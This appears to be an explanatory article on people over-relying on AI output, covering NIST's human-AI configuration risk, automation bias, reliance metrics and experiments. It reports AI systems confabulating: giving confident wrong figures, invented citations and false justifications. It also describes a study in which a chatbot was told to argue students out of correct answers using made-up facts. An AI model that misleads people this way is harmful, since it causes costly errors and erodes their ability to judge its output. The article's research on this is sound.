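# Over-reliance on AI output: confidence signals, disclosure and the division of responsibility between people and AI systems

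## What is the human-AI configuration problem?

A human-AI configuration is the arrangement between a person and an AI system that determines who does which part of the work, what information each gets, and who decides. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists human-AI configuration as one of twelve risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. A bad arrangement can lead people to accept wrong output or reject output that would have helped.

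Suppose a company rents software under a forty-page contract, and an employee asks an AI system for a one-page summary. The summary is clear and nearly all of it is right, but it gives the cancellation notice period as 30 days when the contract requires 90. The employee sends it to a manager, who finds it sensible and approves a plan to cancel in the last month of the term. The company misses the deadline and pays for another year.

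This case raises three questions: what the system showed, what the people did, and who is responsible for the lost money. The system presented the wrong figure in the same confident prose as the right ones, without indicating doubt or citing the relevant clause. The manager could have checked the figure in two minutes by reading the contract's termination clause. Responsibility could lie with the employee who used the tool, the manager who signed, the company, or the firm that sold the system.

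It helps to separate these problems because fixing one can leave the others in place. The supplier might add a link to the relevant clause that the manager never clicks. The company might hold the manager responsible for a mistake that the layout of the summary made nearly invisible.

### NIST's definition

The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) defines human-AI configuration as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead people to treat the system as human when they should not, become emotionally entangled with it, avoid it without good reason, or defer to it too much.

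NIST describes two opposite errors, needless aversion to AI and over-reliance on it. Human experts may avoid AI systems because they know little about how they work, and so deprive themselves or others of the benefits. Over time, people may also over-rely on AI systems, or rate AI content above content from other sources without justification, which NIST attributes to the technology's complexity and increasing reliability. If NIST is right, better systems will not solve the problem by themselves and could make over-reliance worse. Telling everyone to distrust AI is not enough either, since that replaces over-reliance with needless aversion.

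The contract case also involves confabulation, another item on NIST's list. Confabulation, popularly called "hallucination", is false content that a system presents with confidence. NIST includes output that diverges from the material the user supplied, as the notice period did. The harm comes when somebody believes the content and acts on it, so if the manager corrects a confabulation in a summary, the company loses a few minutes.

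NIST published the profile in July 2024 and, as of mid-2026, listed no later edition on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Human-AI configuration is not among those topics. An executive order of September 2026 had the agency replace "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in its current writing, so newer material may look unfamiliar. One example is NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, the page of a research programme that is starting work on how and why employees use generative AI.

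The agency has also studied the subject further without changing the definition. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to find out what organisations track once an AI system is in use. They call the interaction between people and systems "understudied". It came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the literature, and participants asked how to record changes in users' behaviour as they get used to a system.

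One participant in those workshops pointed out that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Such requests can therefore miss over-reliance. The manager who signed the summary was happy with it and would have had nothing to report until the invoice came.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person expects a system to be right or helpful, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. They often go together, but the manager may have had serious doubts about AI summaries and still signed because twelve more documents were waiting. A colleague may think highly of the same system but check every figure because company rules require it.

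For this reason, a questionnaire about trust gives only indirect evidence about reliance. NIST describes trust as an influential predictor of how operators behave, and its researchers tested whether trust scales developed for older kinds of automation also work for AI. They asked federal employees and members of the public to imagine using AI systems in various contexts and to report their trust. The answers mostly fitted existing theory. This is a reasonable check on the scales as measures of an attitude, but it doesn't show how people respond when a real system gives them a wrong answer and they are short of time.

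Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a synthesis of about 50 papers, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output that would have improved the decision. Microsoft says the consequences of these errors include poor joint performance of person and system and people giving up on the product.

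This standard depends on how each case turned out, so a manager who signs a hundred summaries unread, ninety-nine of them correct, has relied appropriately ninety-nine times. Most people would still say that something was wrong with the procedure. It therefore makes sense to also use "over-reliance" to mean handing over a decision that a person ought to have kept, whatever the outcome.

Automation bias is the tendency behind many of these errors: excessive deference to an automated system. It shows up in two ways.

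- In an error of commission, a person acts on something the system got wrong. A pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, or a manager plans around a notice period of 30 days.
- In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. A pilot overlooks a fault that set off no alarm. Or the summary leaves out a clause that doubles the price on renewal, and the manager never thinks to look for one.

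Omissions are probably harder to guard against when the output is a document. A reader who knows the trade might notice a wrong figure because it is on the page, but to notice that the output leaves out a clause, the manager has to read the contract or already know what it should contain.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an automated system even when it does better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, seeing an algorithm make forecasting errors made people less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Over-reliance is more likely to grow where errors stay hidden, so the same person could plausibly show both tendencies, abandoning one tool after a visible error and approving whatever another produces.

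### Origins in aviation and process control

Engineers and psychologists met this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before chatbots. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied plant operators, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operators' remaining work is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

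People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Even motivated people start to lose attention within about half an hour when they watch a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that decay without practice, and operators who seldom run the plant by hand get little of it.

Bainbridge also saw that if a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The manager with the summary has the same problem, since a notice period of 30 days looks acceptable when many contracts have one.

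The term "automation bias" came into use through Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit decisions in the 1990s. They described it as a shortcut in which people use the automated cue instead of looking at the evidence themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid did worse on the monitoring task. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. The participants were students, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found both kinds of error in professional airline pilots a year earlier.

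In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would help "disuse". They traced much disuse to false alarms. If a dangerous fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches every such fault but also goes off on 1% of normal flights, then a thousand flights will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. A crew that starts to ignore the alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will also ignore the true one.

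Parasuraman and Riley also had a category called "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain. This category is relevant to NIST's list of twelve risks. In a footnote on possible ways to group them, NIST places human-AI configuration under misuse by humans. That seems fair for an employee who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report unread. It fits less well when a company gives one manager forty AI summaries a day to approve, because the company has made careful reading impossible.

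In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See added trust to the account. They argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and matters most when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely. They thought trust should match what the system can do and be fine-grained enough to change when the system's ability changes. A manager whose trust in the summaries is about right on average can still go wrong by trusting them equally on the parties' names, which the system almost never gets wrong, and on exceptions buried in a schedule, which it sometimes gets wrong.

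### What generative AI changes

Older research mostly concerned machines with a narrow job. An engine-fire alarm can go off without a fire or stay silent during one, and its maker can test for both. The possible errors in an AI-written contract summary can't all be listed in this way. The summary may contain a wrong number, omit an exception, swap the two parties, or include a term that is common in similar contracts but absent from this one. The system that wrote it will also answer questions about tax, medicine or Python, so a user's experience with it on one kind of task is a poor guide to the next.

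AI systems may also behave differently under the same input conditions, sometimes subtly and sometimes vastly, as Rao and colleagues note. A manager who gets a bad summary, reruns the request and gets a good one has learned much less about when to expect errors than a plant operator who learns that a certain gauge reads high in cold weather.

Fluency removes another cue. Readers often take clumsy or hesitant writing as a sign that the writer is out of their depth, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write smoothly whether or not the content is true. NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how these models work. They predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, which can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements. People often believe the inaccurate ones because the system presents them confidently. A model can also invent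 citations or give a series of logical steps towards a wrong answer, so the manager who asks the system to justify the 30 days may get a false justification.

As the systems improve, the reviewer's job changes in a way that Bainbridge would have recognised. Suppose the manager picks ten clauses out of a hundred at random and compares them with the contract. If the summary has twenty clauses wrong, the manager has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and will learn to be careful. The chance falls to about 27% if three clauses are wrong, and to 10% if only one is.

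The better summary is still an improvement, because the errors that slip past this check fall from an average of eighteen to fewer than three, and then to fewer than one. But the manager now sees less evidence that checking is worth the trouble. Nine checks out of ten find nothing, and a busy person may sensibly stop. The company then depends on the system alone for every clause, including the few where a mistake costs a year's fees.

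## How is over-reliance measured?

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people questions with known answers, showing them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording what they do with it. Researchers can score these records in several ways, and two common measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and used it to study advice between people before it was applied to AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 used a design of this kind. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those four also included a two-step version.

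If the question has a yes-or-no answer, each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person followed it** | Right final answer | Wrong final answer (over-reliance) |
| **Person overrode it** | Wrong final answer (under-reliance) | Right final answer |

The participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice, shows whether the advice changed anything. Suppose the manager with the contract summary had already misread the contract's notice period as 30 days. Approving the summary would look like over-reliance, but the manager would have made the same mistake without the summary. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves out every case in which the person's first answer matched the system's advice.

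Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's output also makes the experiment less like ordinary work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many people never form their own view first, and that people who have given an answer may stay anchored to it. A two-step experiment may therefore find less over-reliance than the same people would show in ordinary work.

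### A worked example

Suppose an AI system reads 100 contracts to determine whether the customer can cancel each one within 60 days. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Two users review its answers and can override any of them by giving the opposite answer.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 78 | 60 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Right answers overridden | 2 | 20 |
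| Wrong answers overridden | 2 | 12 |
| **Final score** | **80** | **72** |

User A accepts 90% of the wrong answers and user B accepts 40%, so A over-relies far more. But A also has the higher score, because B corrects 12 errors and introduces 20. A corrects 2 and introduces 2, which leaves A's score at 80, the same as the company would get without a reviewer.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is 96% for A and 68% for B. The rate doesn't show whether the person agreed when the AI was right. Someone who agrees 96 times could score anywhere from 76, if all four overrides replaced right answers, to 84, if all four replaced wrong ones. At B's agreement rate, scores could range from 48 to 88.

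Schoeffer and colleagues derive these ranges for any level of AI accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who follows fewer than 60 of every 100 answers can't be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose which ones to follow.

### Measures that use the first answer

Now suppose that A and B each answered all 100 questions alone before seeing the AI's answers. Each got 59 right: 45 of the 80 that the AI got right and 14 of the 20 that it got wrong. Each therefore disagrees with the AI on 49 questions. The AI is right on 35 of these, and the user is right on the other 14. Suppose also that neither user changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

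The switching rate is the share of answers that a person changes after seeing the advice. A changes 45 of 100 answers and B changes 17, which is 92% and 35% of the 49 disagreements.

For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a manager expects a cancellation to cost $10,000, the AI system estimates $20,000, and the manager settles on $15,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully. Like the switching rate, the weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good.

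Schemmer and colleagues bring correctness in with two ratios. Relative AI reliance measures how often people accept a correction that they need, and relative self-reliance measures how often they hold on to a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong first answer to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

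$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

User A, who almost always switches to the AI's answer, scores 33 out of 35 (94%) on relative AI reliance but only 2 out of 14 (14%) on relative self-reliance. User B, who usually keeps their own answer, scores 15 out of 35 (43%) and 12 out of 14 (86%) on the same measures.

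Participants in two-step experiments have tended to look more like B. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that was right half the time. Those who saw the advice without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and found corresponding figures of 34% and 80%. The AI was right 77% of the time across those datasets, so people lost a lot of accuracy by sticking to their first answers. They may have done so partly because the experiments ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice.

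### Signal detection

Signal detection theory is a set of methods for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to advice, it separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general willingness to accept it. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right advice that the person follows, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Sensitivity, written $d'$, and response bias, written $c$, are then

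$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.975)$ is 1.96. If someone follows right and wrong advice equally often, $d'$ is zero. The person leans towards accepting advice if $c$ is negative and towards rejecting it if $c$ is positive.

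For user A, $H$ is 0.975 and $F$ is 0.90, so $d'$ is 0.68 and $c$ is −1.62. For user B, $H$ is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.40, so $d'$ is 0.93 and $c$ is −0.21. B is better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but overrides too many answers given that the AI is right four times out of five.

The ranking changes if the AI gets worse. Suppose it is right on only 60 contracts in 100, and each user still follows right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. A would then score about 62 and B would score 69. Their scores are equal when the AI is right about 69% of the time. A company that judged its reviewers by their scores with a good system would keep A, but B might do better if the system were less accurate on a new type of contract.

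These figures include every case, even those where the user already agreed with the AI. Berger and colleagues count only the disagreements. Counted this way, $d'$ is 0.51 for A and 0.89 for B, and B's bias becomes positive, at 0.62. B agrees with the AI quite often overall but tends to reject its answer when they differ. The $d'$ values from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

Signal detection can also show how suspicious a reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as the detection of errors and describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. The best threshold for overriding an answer is

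$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless correction}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

where each cost includes the benefit that the reviewer forgoes. With 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and equal costs, the threshold is 4. The reviewer should override only on evidence that is at least four times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a needless correction, the threshold drops to 0.2, and a slight suspicion is enough.

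The same approach can cover a long AI-written document, which doesn't have a single right answer. Researchers can plant false statements in it, then count how many a person corrects and how many true statements the person changes by mistake. One document usually contains few errors, so rates of exactly 0 or 1 are common, and these make $z$ infinite. Researchers usually fix this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, and by combining several documents. This method can't capture omissions, since there is no statement to correct, so researchers would have to count those separately.

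### A benchmark for good decisions

User B's score of 72 could reflect poor judgement about which answers to trust or too little trust overall. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing a real person with an ideal one who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

They define the reliance level as the probability that a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. For A this is 45 cases out of 49, or 92%, and for B it is 17 out of 49, or 35%. Over-reliance is a higher level than the ideal person's, and under-reliance is a lower one. Under this definition, over-reliance describes someone's overall behaviour rather than a single decision.

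To find the ideal level, suppose the 49 disagreements come in two kinds that a reviewer could recognise. In 35 of them the contract is on the supplier's standard form, and the AI is right 32 times. The other 14 contracts have later amendments, and the AI is right only three times. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the person alone, which here is 80.
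2. The benchmark is the ideal person's score. This person sides with the AI on standard contracts and against it on amended ones, which gives 32 + 11 right answers, plus the 45 on which user and AI were both right from the start. The total is 88, with a reliance level of 35 out of 49, or 71%.
3. An ideal person who has to side with the AI exactly as often as A does would score about 82.3. With B's reliance level, the figure is about 73.1.
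4. The gap between 88 and that restricted score is the reliance loss. The gap between the restricted score and the user's real score is the discrimination loss.

User A loses 5.7 points by siding with the AI too often and 2.3 by picking the wrong cases. User B loses 14.9 points by siding with it too rarely and only 1.1 by picking the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 8 points, to compare experiments.) B would gain most from learning how accurate the AI is. A needs to become more sceptical, starting with amended contracts.

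Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely. The reanalysis confirmed that participants sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

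The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, because an ideal person fitted to the experiment's own data will look unrealistically good, which could exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they reached the same conclusions.

### When people follow more without judging better

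A higher score can easily be mistaken for better judgement, as one experiment shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an AI system's verdict. The researchers chose the listings so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time.

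One group saw only the overall verdict. Other groups also saw written explanations, two separate verdicts (one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details), or all of these. Appropriate reliance, which in this experiment means the share of correct final answers, was 61.8% for the group that saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for the group that saw everything.

People in the group with the full display followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were mostly just agreeing with the AI more, which raises the score when the AI is right three times out of four.

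A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from this. If a person follows a share $a$ of all advice without any ability to tell right from wrong, and the AI is right with probability $p$, their expected score is

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

The group with only the overall verdict followed 64.9% of all advice, and the group with the full display followed 74.1%. People who followed advice at those rates, but chose at random which advice to follow, would score 57.5% and 62.1%. Extra agreement therefore accounts for about 4.6 points of the 5.1-point difference between the groups' scores. The group rates also imply that $d'$, which measures how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice, rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%.

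Agreement between the two verdicts seems to have reassured people. When the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details matched, showing them to participants reduced how often they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so a match was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. Participants couldn't have known this, since they got no feedback, and in many real systems a match probably is a good sign. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they provided less evidence than two independent appraisers would.

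The evidence that people followed the verdicts more often is stronger than the evidence that they missed more errors. Only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, and the differences in how the four groups handled them could be due to chance.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

A questionnaire is much cheaper to run than an experiment with known correct answers, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or usefulness.

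The hotel-review experiment shows that such ratings can fail to reflect differences in reliance. Schemmer and colleagues gave one group advice alone and another group advice with the influential words highlighted. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the trust ratings alone would have suggested that the highlighting had no effect. But relative AI reliance was 30% in one group and 39% in the other.

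A trust rating also measures a person's opinion of the system as a whole, while people accept or reject its answers one at a time. User A might rate the system six out of seven, which seems fair for one that is right 80% of the time, but that rating wouldn't show that A had accepted 18 of the system's 20 errors.

Time pressure can also make people's reliance on AI differ from their trust in it, as it did for the manager who doubted AI summaries but signed anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues name perceived risk and self-confidence as other factors.

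*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard and a chat assistant for industrial decisions, measured "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later tasks. This is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but people can't say in advance how they will treat an error they don't notice.

### When following the AI is rational

If a system is usually right, accepting its answers may be the best policy, even though it guarantees some over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument by distinguishing two ways to grade a decision. Outcome-graded reliance, Microsoft's standard, depends on how each case turned out. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person could expect, when they decided, that the AI would do better than they would.

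Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which an AI system makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is graded by outcome, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though the officer had no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and this is still a good choice in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

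User A's behaviour looks much better in this light. Working alone, A gets 59 contracts right, while the AI gets 80. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that A can detect, A should accept all its answers. But if A can see which contracts have amendments, accepting the AI's answers on those is a mistake in strategy too, because the AI is usually wrong when it and A disagree about them.

The effort of checking also matters. Suppose it costs $2 of a manager's time to check a clause, and the AI is wrong about one clause in a hundred. If a mistake in a minor clause costs $50, the expected loss from not checking is 50 cents, so checking costs more than it saves. If a mistake in the notice period costs $30,000, the expected loss is $300, and the manager should check it.

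*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In one of them, with 114 participants, over-reliance fell when the reward for a right answer rose. The researchers conclude that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose whether checking is worth the effort, and so over-reliance isn't an unavoidable flaw in how people think.

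The effort of checking can't explain every case of over-reliance. Participants in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation followed the faulty aid even though checking their other instruments took very little effort. A rational policy on when to check also requires a reasonable idea of how often the system is wrong on that kind of case, and a manager who never checks has little chance to form one.

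A choice that is rational for the reviewer may also be bad for the employer, because the manager spends the two minutes but the company pays the extra year's fees. A reviewer who accepts everything, even for a good reason, can't do better than the AI alone, so a company that hired that person to catch the AI's errors is paying for checks that aren't being done.

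## How often do people accept wrong AI answers, and why?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and found that people who consulted a chatbot on a reasoning puzzle followed its wrong answers about three times out of four. The researchers planted these wrong answers and made them far more frequent than they would be with a current system. The figure therefore measures how people respond to an error when one occurs, and is only weak evidence of how often they come to harm.

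### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly, and finding the right one takes some thought. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

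In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 people had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each question, which they could ask anything or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. The third experiment repeated this with 450 people. About half of them earned $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each right answer and were told after each question whether they had got it right.

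| Share of right answers | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants never opened the chat on nearly half of the questions, and the last two columns include those questions. When participants in the first experiment did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

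These numbers account for almost the whole result. If people who left the chat closed did as well as people who had no chatbot, and everyone else scored according to how often they followed its advice, the group would get about 71% right when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. The actual scores were very close to these.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer without help. More than half of the answers in the group without a chatbot were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure of harm.

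Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every question, participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

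In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without the limit. Among participants under time pressure who used the chat at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the chatbot's advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The chatbot made up for their lack of time as long as its advice was correct.

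Payment and feedback helped more, raising the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. But accuracy rose about as much on questions where the chatbot was right or absent, so people who were trying hard still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

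Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer. At work, people can often say they don't know. For example, a manager who isn't sure about a notice period can leave the field blank and ask a lawyer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer.

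In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In another experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Later experiments paid participants $0.10 for a right answer, deducted $0.10 for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". The last one also displayed the AI's answer with every question, much as search engines now do, instead of letting participants choose whether to ask.

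| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. If they had used its answers only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have got the same number right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

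Participants who had AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer. Under the payment rule, answering was profitable on average if the chance of being right was above 50%, and at their level of confidence they could expect to gain almost 5 cents per question. Instead they lost about 6 cents, because only 17% of their answers were right, while participants without AI lost about 1 cent. The participants with AI overestimated how often its answers were right, and they had no feedback to correct that belief.

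Before collecting data, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that money would make people say "I don't know" more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They reported that the prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. Where money made people more cautious, it did so by a similar amount with and without AI. Money also made people ask the AI less and override it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than without AI.

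### Causes of over-reliance

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people accept wrong AI answers: they want to save effort, they read fluent writing as a sign of competence, they misjudge their own knowledge, and they get used to the system being right.

The best evidence that effort affects over-reliance is that incentives change behaviour. Payment reduced the number of questions on which Marcoccia's participants asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Logs of how people use chatbots are also consistent with this. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. People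 who let more errors through tended to skip the task's instructions and copy whole sections of the chatbot's output, while those who let fewer through read carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. The chatbot's convenience may also make effort feel less worthwhile afterwards. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

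But the wish to save effort leaves much of this over-reliance unexplained. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat slightly less often under a 30-second limit (49.9% of the time, against 53.9% without it), though they should have opened it more often if their main aim was to save work. In the keystroke study, some of the participants who over-relied heavily did put in some effort. They hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but they asked the same chatbot that had made the error, and then accepted the error anyway.

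That behaviour fits better with the idea that a fluent answer seems like a competent one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered questions on physics, logic and probability, then got advice on some of them. In one of the four experiments, the AI argued against each student on a question the student had answered correctly and with, on average, 95% confidence. Students changed their answer 42% of the time after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17% after a one-line message that only stated the wrong answer.

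The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make up facts, so the difference reflects the arguments as well as the smooth prose. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a cleaner comparison, an experiment by Mark Steyvers and others with 301 people. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

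A convincing adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ. People may hold more firmly to decisions about their own values than to answers about physics, though this experiment alone can't establish that.

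People seem to have some sense of when they need help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. Participants were more likely to ask for AI advice when they had low confidence in themselves and high confidence in the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers removed a key step from each AI-written plan and chose at random who got the advice. Participants who got it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Those who used it wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step, an error of omission.

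Koch describes a similar pattern in work by Daniela Fernandes and others on logic problems from law school admission tests. In one experiment, AI raised participants' scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most without AI, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used it, so people who were good at the task overrated their results too.

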